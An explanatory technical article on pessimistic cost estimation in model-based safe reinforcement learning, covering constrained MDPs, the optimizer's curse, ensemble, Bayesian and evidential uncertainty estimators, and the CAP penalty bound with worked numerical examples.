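# Pessimistic cost estimation in safe reinforcement learning with ensembles and Bayesian world models

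## Safe reinforcement learning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm within a limit. This matters most for systems that learn in the real world, where the agent will sometimes try actions that break equipment or injure people.

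An agent can avoid some of these accidents by learning a model of its environment and testing its behaviour in the model first. A robot that can predict where a movement leads and what damage it causes can discard a bad plan without carrying it out. But the model is learned from limited data and may underestimate harm where data are scarce. Pessimistic cost estimation methods raise the predicted harm wherever the model is uncertain. Some measure uncertainty by how much predictions differ within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task, and others use Bayesian statistics.

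### The constrained Markov decision process

Safe reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed the CMDP as the standard framework for safe exploration. In one of its test tasks, for example, a small robot drives towards a goal across a flat floor with circular hazards on it. The robot earns reward for approaching the goal, and each step it spends inside a hazard adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

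Let rₜ and cₜ be the reward and cost at step t, and let E stand for the average over everything random in the episode. A policy π then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

R(π) = E[Σₜ rₜ]  and  C(π) = E[Σₜ cₜ]

The CMDP asks the agent to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. With d = 25, the robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards on average. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible. One that averages 30 is infeasible, however fast it reaches its goals. The limit applies to the average only, so a policy that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and 500 in the twentieth still passes. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a limit on the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.

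Ray and colleagues give two reasons to keep cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a penalty for each hazard. First, nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a penalty may stop it from learning anything. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually yields a safe policy, it does not ensure that the agent stays within the cost limit during training.

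The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable one. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes it as the most commonly used approach to constrained reinforcement learning. It turns the constrained problem into

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, then updates λ, and repeats. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use the update

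λ ← max(0, λ + μ(C(π) − d))

with a positive step size μ. Suppose μ is 0.01. If the robot's policy costs 30, λ rises by 0.05 and hazards weigh more in the next round. If the policy costs 20, λ falls by the same amount and the robot can afford shorter routes past the hazards. The method depends on a good estimate of C(π). An estimate that is too low pushes λ down just when it ought to rise.

Much of that estimate comes from a critic, a neural network that predicts the total future reward of following the policy from a given state. A cost critic predicts the total future cost instead. When the robot rolls towards a hazard at speed, its cost at that step is still 0, but a good cost critic already predicts a high future cost because the robot is about to spend several steps inside the hazard.

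### Learning inside a model

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the current state and action. Safe agents also use it to predict cost. In the loop that As and colleagues describe, the agent acts in the real environment, stores what happened, and fits the model to the stored data. It then uses the model to plan, and returns to the environment with better behaviour to collect more data.

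An agent can plan at decision time by comparing many possible action sequences and executing the start of the best one, but this can be slow. The alternative, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls background planning, is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. These are sequences of states, rewards and costs that the model generates one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

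Imagined rollouts are usually short. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained the policy of SafeDreamer, an agent that can learn from camera images, on rollouts of 15 steps. An episode is far longer, so the cost critic has to estimate the costs beyond the rollout. The overall estimate combines the costs that the model predicts along the rollout with the critic's values for the states in it. Errors can therefore come from the predicted movement, the predicted cost of a state, or the critic.

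Learning a world model reduces the need for real interaction because a model fitted to one batch of real steps can generate any number of imagined ones, though this takes computation. The gain is larger for safety than for reward. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard model-free methods, which learn directly from experience, must keep running into harm to learn about it unless they store old experience. An agent with a world model can run into the same imagined hazard repeatedly without causing damage. As and colleagues add that fewer real steps mean less supervision when a person must watch over training.

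There is a catch in the mathematics. Write p for the true dynamics of the environment and p̂ for the learned model. The agent should satisfy C(π, p) ≤ d, but it can only check its policy against the model, so the problem it solves, as Huang and colleagues write it out, is

maximise R(π, p̂) subject to C(π, p̂) ≤ d

A policy can satisfy the second constraint while violating the first. The data used to update the multiplier λ also matter. Yarden As and colleagues update λ from the costs that the model predicts, so a model that underestimates cost also lowers the weight on cost. One variant of SafeDreamer updates λ from the costs of real episodes, which corrects the weight, but only after the harm has occurred.

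### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If a robot's wheels slip by a small random amount on every push, then after a million pushes the model can estimate the distribution of slips accurately but still cannot predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the robot has never braked from full speed, the model's estimate of the stopping distance is unreliable, but a few trials would be enough to correct it.

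Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether further information would reduce them, and they warn that the answer depends on the setting. Extra input features can make an apparently random outcome predictable. If engineers gave the robot a sensor for damp floors, for example, some of its slips would become predictable. The distinction is clearer when the sensors and the type of model are fixed. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, locates epistemic uncertainty in the trained model's parameters, which more training data would help estimate more precisely.

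A CMDP requires different treatment for randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the model. The expected cost C(π) already averages over a robot's random slips, so it needs no safety margin for them if the model estimates their distribution accurately. It does need a margin for uncertainty about the robot's stopping distance. A method that confused the two would steer the robot away from every slippery patch of floor, and more driving data from those patches wouldn't change this, because the slips would still be random.

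### Why an unbiased model still approves unsafe policies

Even if a model has no systematic error, and overestimates some costs as much as it underestimates others, its errors don't cancel when the agent uses it to choose a policy. They would cancel if the agent picked its policy at random. But the agent picks the policy that looks best, and a policy can look good because the model underestimates its cost.

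Take ten candidate policies for the robot, each with a true expected cost of 30. The budget is 25, so none is feasible. The model predicts the cost of each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 5. Every single prediction is unbiased. The lowest of ten such predictions, however, lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

30 − 1.54 × 5 = 22.3

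The policy with the lowest predicted cost among the ten therefore has a prediction of about 22.3 on average, well within the budget of 25, but its actual cost is 30 when the robot carries it out. With only four candidates, the average lowest prediction is already below 25. The agent can make this mistake even if it isn't looking for the lowest cost. Each policy has a 16% chance of a prediction below 25, so there is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet the budget, and an agent seeking reward will choose whichever one does.

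*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which has been familiar in decision analysis since then, and is the source of the factor of 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the factor with a short proof, which carries over to costs as follows. Let A be the policy with the lowest predicted cost and B the policy with the lowest true cost. The prediction for A minus the true cost of A is at most the prediction for A minus the true cost of B, because B has the lowest true cost. That second difference is at most the prediction for B minus the true cost of B, because A has the lowest prediction. The last difference averages zero because the model is unbiased. The first difference therefore averages zero or less, so the chosen policy costs, on average, at least as much as the model predicted.

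The example deliberately uses the worst case, ten equally bad policies. The effect shrinks as the true costs move apart, a conclusion that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Policies that cross the same unexplored floor will share much of their error, so a thousand similar policies are not equivalent to a thousand independent draws. But shared error is also dangerous, because if the model underestimates the size of a hazard, it underestimates the cost of every route past it, and the agent has no better estimate to compare them with.

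Training a policy against a learned model searches through a very large number of candidate policies, and the search can find ones that exploit the model's errors. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reports policies that scored high rewards in the learned model and low ones in the real environment. Training on several models at once reduced the problem, most visibly for simulated robots with complicated movement, where a single model left more errors to exploit. Those experiments concerned reward, but with cost the same mechanism produces policies that are safe in the learned model but not in the real environment.

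Pessimism counters this selection effect by raising the predicted cost to allow for epistemic uncertainty before the agent compares a policy with the budget. Adding one standard deviation, 5, to each of the ten predictions raises the average of the lowest to 27.3, which is over the budget, and reduces the chance that at least one infeasible policy passes from 82% to about 21%. Many reinforcement learning agents already apply pessimism to reward by training two critics and using the lower value. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an underestimate may slow improvement, while an overestimate can drive the policy towards actions that only seem valuable. For cost, the cautious choice is the higher value.

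The margin also makes the test reject more feasible policies. A policy with a true cost of 22 and the same prediction error would pass the unadjusted test 73% of the time, but only 34% of the time with the margin. It is therefore useful to measure uncertainty separately for each policy. If this policy stays on familiar floor, where the standard deviation is 1, it needs a margin of only 1 and passes about 98% of the time.

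Smith and Winkler instead recommended blending each estimate with a prior expectation of the true value. With the right prior, the chosen estimate is correct on average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. An estimate that is correct on average can also fall below the true cost much of the time, so it gives little assurance that a policy stays within its cost limit.

### Safety Gym and its measures

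Most experiments in this field use two related sets of simulated tasks. The first is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can have one of three tasks: reach a goal, press the correct button, or push a box to a target. The obstacles include hazards to stay out of, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route. By default, any unsafe contact makes the cost of that step 1. The 1,000-step episodes and the budget of 25 in the robot example come from the original experiments, and later work has often kept them.

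Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after a library it relied on stopped receiving updates. They added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant") and more tasks, and made the scenes more realistic for agents that see only through a camera. Their formal definition of the CMDP also discounts future costs, which changes what a budget means. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but to only about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

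Ray and colleagues recommended three measures:

- **Reward return:** the average total reward per episode.
- **Cost return:** the average total cost per episode, which one compares with the budget.
- **Cost rate:** all the cost incurred during training, divided by the number of training steps.

The first two measures describe the policy at a given moment, usually the end of training, while the third describes the whole process of learning. For example, two training runs of ten million steps, the length that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, could both end with a policy that has an average cost of 20 per episode. One run might stay at that level throughout, while the other averages 100 in the first half and 20 in the second. Judged by their final policies, the runs are equally safe, but their cost rates are 0.02 and 0.06, which amount to 200,000 and 600,000 unsafe steps.

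For a budget of 25, the matching cost rate is 25/1,000, or 0.025. A run at or below that rate kept to the budget on average, although Ray and colleagues concede that an average can hide large swings between safe and unsafe episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. That is enough when training takes place in a simulator and only the finished policy is deployed in the real world. When a robot learns in the real world, collisions during training matter too, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) release accordingly stated the aim as agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

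## How ensembles and Bayesian models measure uncertainty

For each state and action, a pessimistic agent needs to estimate how far the model's prediction could be off for lack of data. It can't compute the actual error without the real dynamics, so it relies on estimators, which differ a good deal in what they measure.

### Probabilistic ensembles

The standard estimator comes from PETS, an agent that Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). Its model is an ensemble of five neural networks. For a given state and action, network i outputs a mean μᵢ, its best guess of the next state, and a variance σᵢ², the noise it expects around that guess. If the state is a single number and y is the next state that actually followed, training minimises

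(y − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² + log σᵢ²

averaged over the data. A small variance makes errors expensive in the first term, and a large variance is expensive in the second. The best variance is therefore the average squared error that remains after the network has fitted the mean. If it has fitted the mean well, what remains is the noise of the environment.

To make the networks differ, Chua and colleagues train each one on N steps drawn with replacement from the N recorded steps. Each network's training set therefore repeats some steps and omits about 37% of them. These differences have little effect where data are plentiful, so the networks agree there, but their predictions tend to diverge far from the data, where no examples constrain them.

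Now treat the ensemble's prediction as a draw from one of its B networks, picked at random. Its variance splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/B) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/B) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first part, the average predicted noise, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the spread of the means, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

For the robot that has never braked from full speed, three networks might predict stopping distances of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 metres, with variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The noise is the average of these variances, 0.02. The disagreement is the variance of the three predicted distances, which lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 from their mean of 1.3, so it is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The total variance is 0.08. In standard deviations, the noise is 14 cm and the disagreement is 24 cm. More braking trials should bring the disagreement down towards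 zero, but not the noise.

The spread of the means measures how much a few fitted functions differ. It misses any error they all share, and it has no stated probability of containing the true value. The PETS results also provide little evidence about its quality, because a single probabilistic network, which has no epistemic estimate, came second to the probabilistic ensembles that earned the most reward on most tasks.

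### When learned noise stands in for disagreement

Some agents use an ensemble but ignore its disagreement. *MOPO* (2020) describes an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from its reward. The penalty is proportional to

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ holds the standard deviations that network i predicts and the bars denote their overall size. For a single number, u is just the largest σᵢ. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same measure in the state-based version of CAP, an agent that adds the penalty to predicted cost. The means do not appear in the formula, so however far apart they are, u stays the same.

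Problems can arise, for example, when the robot brakes on a damp patch of floor that it has crossed thousands of times, or when it brakes from full speed for the first time and all three networks happen to predict low noise.

| Situation | Predicted means (m) | Predicted standard deviation, all networks (m) | MOPO's measure | Standard deviation of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp floor, familiar | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
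| Full speed, unfamiliar | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

MOPO's measure gives the familiar damp floor six times the penalty of the untried full-speed manoeuvre. Too large a penalty on the floor only reduces reward, but too small a penalty on the manoeuvre is dangerous because the agent adds almost no margin where it has no experience.

Chua and colleagues point out that the training loss doesn't control the predicted variance away from the training data, where they saw it collapse to zero or explode. They fixed this by confining the variance to the range it takes on the training data. This prevents a collapse to zero, but the model can still predict as little variance for an untried manoeuvre at full speed as for a familiar one on a dry floor.

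*MOPO* justifies its measure partly on practical grounds. The measure is meant to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and it uses the largest value in the ensemble to be cautious. The estimator has no theoretical guarantee, as the paper states, but it worked fairly well. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the true squared error of the predicted next state, using data from policies other than the one that produced the training data. For two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, MOPO's measure had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.71 with the error, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The square root of the total variance did slightly better, at 0.82 and 0.79.

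A likely reason for the good result is that a network also predicts higher variance where it fits the data badly, so the "noise" includes some model error. But the comparison assumed deterministic dynamics, so it had no equivalent of the damp floor. Only the spread of the means handles both the damp floor and the full-speed case correctly. The total variance would catch the full-speed case, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but it too would fail on the damp floor, at 0.30.

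MOPO's measure also depends on the number of networks in the ensemble. It takes the largest value across the networks, and the largest of ten values tends to exceed the largest of five, so a penalty scale tuned for one ensemble may not suit another. In the same experiments, the total variance changed much less as networks were added.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process doesn't have the problem of arbitrary values far from the data. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, and then conditions on the data. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the data points, k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new input x and those points, and σ² the noise variance. The epistemic variance at x is

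k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

After a single noiseless observation, a Gaussian process with the common kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²) has variance 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, so it must rise as the agent moves away from its data. How fast it rises depends on the kernel, and common kernels assume smooth functions, whereas a robot's motion is not smooth when it hits something.

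The other difficulty with Gaussian processes is computation, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. In the PETS experiments, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed the ensemble at swinging up a pole on a cart, but Chua and colleagues could not feasibly run it on their larger tasks. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that even for a cart and pole, calculating the predictive uncertainty took most of the computing time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues cite poor scalability as a limit of safety filters that rely on Gaussian processes, and build theirs on probabilistic ensembles.

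### SWAG and latent disagreement

Ensembles also need a lot of computation and memory when each member is a large world model. LAMBDA, an agent developed by As and colleagues, learns from camera images with a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a network that condenses past images and actions into a latent state. They chose a method called SWAG over an ensemble because it needs less computation and memory.

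SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits a Gaussian to weights recorded during training. Each update uses a random batch of data, so the weights keep moving around a good solution, and SWAG records them at intervals. If the recorded values of one weight are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, its Gaussian has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of about 0.027. Drawing a value for every weight gives a posterior sample, which is a complete world model slightly different from the other samples. The agent can draw five of these models and measure how much their predictions differ, as it would with an ensemble.

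In its simplest form, SWAG stores two numbers per weight, while an ensemble of five stores five and must train all five models. The full method also keeps some recent weights to capture correlations. SWAG mainly reduces training and storage, since the agent must still run every model it draws. These models are less diverse than an ensemble's because they all come from the neighbourhood of one training run, whereas ensemble members start from different weights and can end up far apart. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the training algorithm's step size as well as on how much data the agent has.

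An option that needs less compute is to keep one world model and add an ensemble of small networks. In Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020), each small network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Plan2Explore uses the networks' disagreement as a reward for exploring. In the image-based version of CAP, Ma and colleagues used this disagreement as a penalty on cost.

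*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up in which five networks, each with five layers, learn to match the latent states that the world model infers from real images. Training these networks doesn't change the world model. Their disagreement measures uncertainty only about the step from one latent state to the next. If the world model's cost predictor has never seen a certain type of hazard and gives it the same cost as open floor, the networks can agree perfectly while the predicted cost is wrong. Latent states also have no physical unit, so the size of the disagreement is hard to interpret until the agent multiplies it by a penalty scale.

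### Evidential networks and MUARL

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single forward pass. It predicts a distribution over the unknown mean and variance, instead of one value for each. *SEVI* (2026), which uses such a network as a safety critic for real robots, writes the distribution as

μ ~ Normal(m, σ²/ν),  σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The network outputs m, ν, α and β. For α above 1, the expected noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance of the mean is that amount divided by ν, so ν acts like a count of observations. With α = 3 and β = 0.04, the expected noise variance is 0.02. If ν is 1/3, the epistemic variance is 0.06, the same split as in the braking example. If ν is 100, it is 0.0002. But the network predicts ν instead of counting observations, so ν can be wrong in unfamiliar states for the same reason that a predicted variance can.

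MUARL, an agent from 2026, applies the idea to a latent world model. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an extension of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans at decision time with a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) adapted MPPI to latent models, and *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the TD-MPC2 version. At each step the agent works as follows:

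1. It encodes the current state and uses its learned policy to propose some action sequences.
2. It draws many more sequences from a Gaussian.
3. It runs all of them through the model and scores each by its predicted return.
4. It keeps the best and moves the Gaussian towards them, giving higher scores more weight.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times, carries out one action, and starts the next search from the Gaussian's latest mean.

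MUARL changes the scoring by penalising a sequence both for exceeding the cost limit and for model uncertainty, and it adjusts the weights on the two penalties with Lagrange multipliers. It treats uncertainty as a separate constraint, whereas an agent that adds uncertainty to cost can accept a very uncertain sequence if the predicted cost is low enough to keep the total within the limit.

In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's evidential estimates detected unfamiliar inputs much better than normalizing flows (networks that estimate how probable an input is) and stochastic ensembles. On navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, versions of MUARL met the cost limit more often and accumulated less cost than model-free agents and other model-based ones, with competitive task performance. MUARL required a modest amount of extra computation. These results are encouraging, but detecting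 an unfamiliar input is different from detecting that its predicted cost is too low.

### Carrying uncertainty along a rollout

The estimators described so far measure uncertainty over a single step, but a policy's cost depends on many steps. Suppose three networks predict that a robot moves 9, 10 or 11 cm per step. If each network predicts all ten steps of its own rollout, the final positions are 90, 100 and 110 cm, with a standard deviation of 8.2 cm. If the agent instead picks a network at random at every step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is 2.6 cm.

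Chua and colleagues tested both schemes in PETS, using 20 simulated copies of the state, which they call particles. When each particle stays with one network, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. The variance among particles of the same network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic. This scheme also fits the problem better because the true dynamics don't change from step to step, so a network that overestimates speed now will probably do so again.

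RWM-U, a world model for robots, instead follows a single averaged path in each rollout. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), Li, Krause and Hutter put five prediction heads on one shared recurrent network, which reads the last 32 observations. Each head outputs a mean and a variance. The model averages the five means to predict the next observation and uses that prediction as input for the next step. The variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. In the example above, this gives one path to 100 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm at every step. The uncertainty grows only when the path reaches inputs on which the heads disagree more.

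When a world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, ran on its own predictions, its error grew. The epistemic uncertainty estimate followed the error closely, while the aleatoric estimate stayed low. Li and colleagues then trained policies on 100-step imagined rollouts, subtracting λ times the uncertainty from the reward. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high imagined rewards, but the robot collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, it stood still or barely moved. With λ at 1, it walked stably, including on the physical robot.

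RWM-U predicts physical quantities such as joint positions, but Berger and colleagues found that the same approach can fail in an RSSM, the type of latent model that LAMBDA uses. They ran 50-step imagined rollouts on four simulated control tasks and replayed the same actions in the simulator. For unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high and soon fell to the level seen for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined rollouts seemed to drift back towards well-known latent states, whether or not the real robot would have gone there. Berger and colleagues describe this drift as an observation, not a definitive finding, but the gap between uncertainty and error appeared in both versions of the RSSM they tested.

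The same rollouts overestimated reward. Berger and colleagues did not measure cost. But if most of an agent's experience is safe, a drift towards familiar states would presumably make imagined rollouts look too safe as well. Short rollouts give the drift less time to build up.

### Errors that hide cost

A cost penalty can work without an accurate estimate of every error, because it needs a margin only where the model underestimates cost. The estimated uncertainty must be large in those regions.

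Disagreement between networks doesn't show whether their average prediction is too high or too low, or whether an error would affect safety. In the earlier example, three networks predicted stopping distances of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 metres. If a hazard begins 1.5 metres ahead, the average prediction stops short of it, but one of the three networks predicts that the agent will enter it, so a margin is justified. If the hazard begins 3 metres ahead, the networks disagree just as much, but all three predict that the agent will stop well before it, so the penalty only reduces reward.

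Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If the data contain no falls, every network may predict that the robot stays upright. The ANYmal experiments may be an example of this problem. A policy trained on 800,000 simulated steps and 200,000 real ones scored 0.91 on the real robot, compared with 0.88 for a model-free policy trained in a simulator. With 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real steps, the score fell to 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the real data, which contained few risky events for the model to learn from.

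Policy training also steers the policy toward errors that an estimator misses. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested the penalties on policies that had exploited the model's errors. The rank correlation for the total standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.79 on Hopper.

In some tasks, errors in the predicted dynamics are not the main cause of harm. *Learning from World Feedback* reports that penalties on dynamics uncertainty raised an agent's collision rate from 26% to 34%. In the same experiments, four world models worked equally well for planning, although their errors differed by up to a factor of two. This suggests that avoiding uncertain predictions had little benefit, and it may have pushed the agent towards familiar routes close to obstacles. The paper proposes measuring danger more directly, for example by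 the distance to the nearest obstacle or the time before a collision.

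## Adding a penalty for model error to predicted cost

After an agent estimates its uncertainty about the next state, it must convert a possible error, such as 24 cm in the stopping distance, into an amount of cost. CAP does this with an uncertainty penalty, which Ma and colleagues derived from a bound on how much a model can underestimate cost. They adapted the bound from an argument about reward in *MOPO*.

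### The cost simulation lemma

As before, p is the true dynamics and p̂ the learned model. Costs are now discounted, so that C(π, p) = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] with a discount factor γ below 1. Let V(s) be the true expected future cost of following the policy from state s. The cost simulation lemma is

C(π, p) − C(π, p̂) ≤ γβ · E_p̂[Σₜ γᵗ D(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here E_p̂ is an average over rollouts in the model, and D(s, a) is the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. Each function in a chosen set F of functions of the state has an average under each distribution, and D is the largest difference between the two averages. The constant β must be large enough that V is β times some function in F. The lemma limits the gap between true and predicted cost to a constant times the model's error, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the model.

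The proof swaps the model for reality one step at a time:

1. Let Hⱼ be the expected cost of a rollout that follows the model for its first j steps and the true dynamics afterwards. Then H₀ is the true cost C(π, p), and as j grows, Hⱼ approaches the predicted cost C(π, p̂).
2. Hⱼ and Hⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition, the one out of state sⱼ. Both rollouts follow the model before it and reality after it, so the expected cost from the next state s′ onwards is V(s′) in both cases. Therefore Hⱼ − Hⱼ₊₁ is γʲ⁺¹ times the average of V(s′) under p minus its average under p̂, for the states sⱼ that the policy reaches in the model.
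3. Adding up these differences for all j cancels every term except H₀ and the limit, which leaves C(π, p) − C(π, p̂).
4. Since V is β times a function in F, each difference in the average of V is at most βD(sⱼ, aⱼ). Substituting this gives the lemma.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the robot slides into a hazard at one step, when the real chance is 30%. Let V, the true expected future cost, be 10 from the hazard and 2 from the open floor. The average of V is then 2.8 under the model and 4.4 in reality, so the model's error at this step lowers the predicted cost by 1.6, before discounting.

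*MOPO* gives these steps in full. The shorter proof in CAP's appendix omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and uses the model's value function in place of the true one, but the lemma is correct.

The average on the right is over imagined rollouts, so the agent can evaluate it before taking a real step. The same argument works with the model and reality exchanged, but the average is then over the states that the policy visits in reality, which the agent could find only by running the policy untested. The bound still holds if the real robot strays from the imagined path, because the robot has to leave the path from some state on it, and the bound allows for the error at that state and all the future cost that may follow.

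### The penalised constraint

The agent still doesn't know D, because D depends on the true dynamics. Suppose, however, that it has a function u with u(s, a) ≥ D(s, a) for every state and action. CAP then replaces the original constraint with

E_p̂[Σₜ γᵗ(cₜ + γβ u(sₜ, aₜ))] ≤ d

By the lemma, the left side is at least C(π, p), so any policy that meets the penalised constraint in the model is feasible in reality. Because the inequality holds for all policies at once, this is true however many policies the agent searches. The selection effect that let one of ten bad policies through can't occur, because none of the ten would have a penalised cost below its true cost.

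The penalty can also rule out feasible policies. The model may overestimate a policy's cost by as much as it may underestimate it, and the penalty is then added to that overestimate. A feasible policy is therefore certain to pass only if its true cost is below the budget by at least twice its total penalty. This margin is small for a policy that stays where the model is accurate. *MOPO* derives the same factor of two for lost reward.

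The argument requires the true cost value to be bounded. This is easy to satisfy because if each step costs between 0 and c_max, then V is at most c_max/(1 − γ), and β can take that value. The argument also requires a u that covers the model's error everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited but will search, and this is much harder to find. Finally, the lemma assumes that the agent knows the cost function. If the agent must learn it, a hazard that it wrongly believes has zero cost adds no penalty, even if it predicts movement accurately. *MOPO* suggests treating a learned reward as part of the next state, so that u must also cover errors in the reward, and the same method would work for costs.

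### The theorem for finite state spaces

With a finite number of states, the agent can obtain a valid u by counting. Let there be S states and A actions, let n(s, a) be the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and let the model's transition probabilities be the observed frequencies. CAP's theorem sets

u(s, a) = √( S / (8 n(s, a)) · ln(4SA/δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the penalised constraint with this u is feasible in the real environment. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so halving the penalty takes four times as much data.

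A corollary extends the result to a training run of K episodes, each with a new model and policy. It allows each episode a failure probability of δ/K, so the total is at most δ. This changes 4SA in the formula to 4KSA. The increase is small because K is inside the logarithm.

The corollary's proof skips a step. The bound on the frequencies holds for a number of visits fixed in advance, but in training the number of visits depends on earlier outcomes. An appendix to *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows how to fix this kind of gap. The method assigns each state and action an endless list of random outcomes, and the nth visit reveals the nth entry. The bound holds for the first n entries for any fixed n, and adding up the failure probabilities for all possible n extends it to any number of visits the agent makes. In CAP's formula, this replaces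 K with the largest possible number of visits.

Ma and colleagues call the corollary a guarantee of zero training violations, but it concerns expected cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns against reading such a theorem as a guarantee for every trajectory. The corollary also covers only policies that solve the penalised problem, and CAP collects its first data with a random policy, which may be unsafe.

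### How large the penalty is

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a grid of 64 cells with four possible moves. With δ = 0.05 and 100 visits to every pair of state and action, the theorem gives

u = √( 64/800 · ln(4 · 64 · 4/0.05) ) = √(0.08 × 9.93) ≈ 0.89

The theorem measures model error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem rules out very little after 25,600 steps of perfectly even exploration.

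The penalised constraint multiplies u by γβ. If a step costs at most 1, β is 1/(1 − γ), and the results are as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Multiplier γβ | Added cost per step at 100 visits | Visits per pair for an added cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.0 | about 640,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 88 | about 78 million |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty adds 88 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. Over a whole rollout, the penalties add up to about 8,800, while a policy's true discounted cost is at most 100. The bound is valid, but no policy can satisfy the constraint unless the budget is so large that no constraint is needed. At a discount factor of 0.9, reducing the added cost to 0.1 per step would take about 165 million steps in a world of 64 cells.

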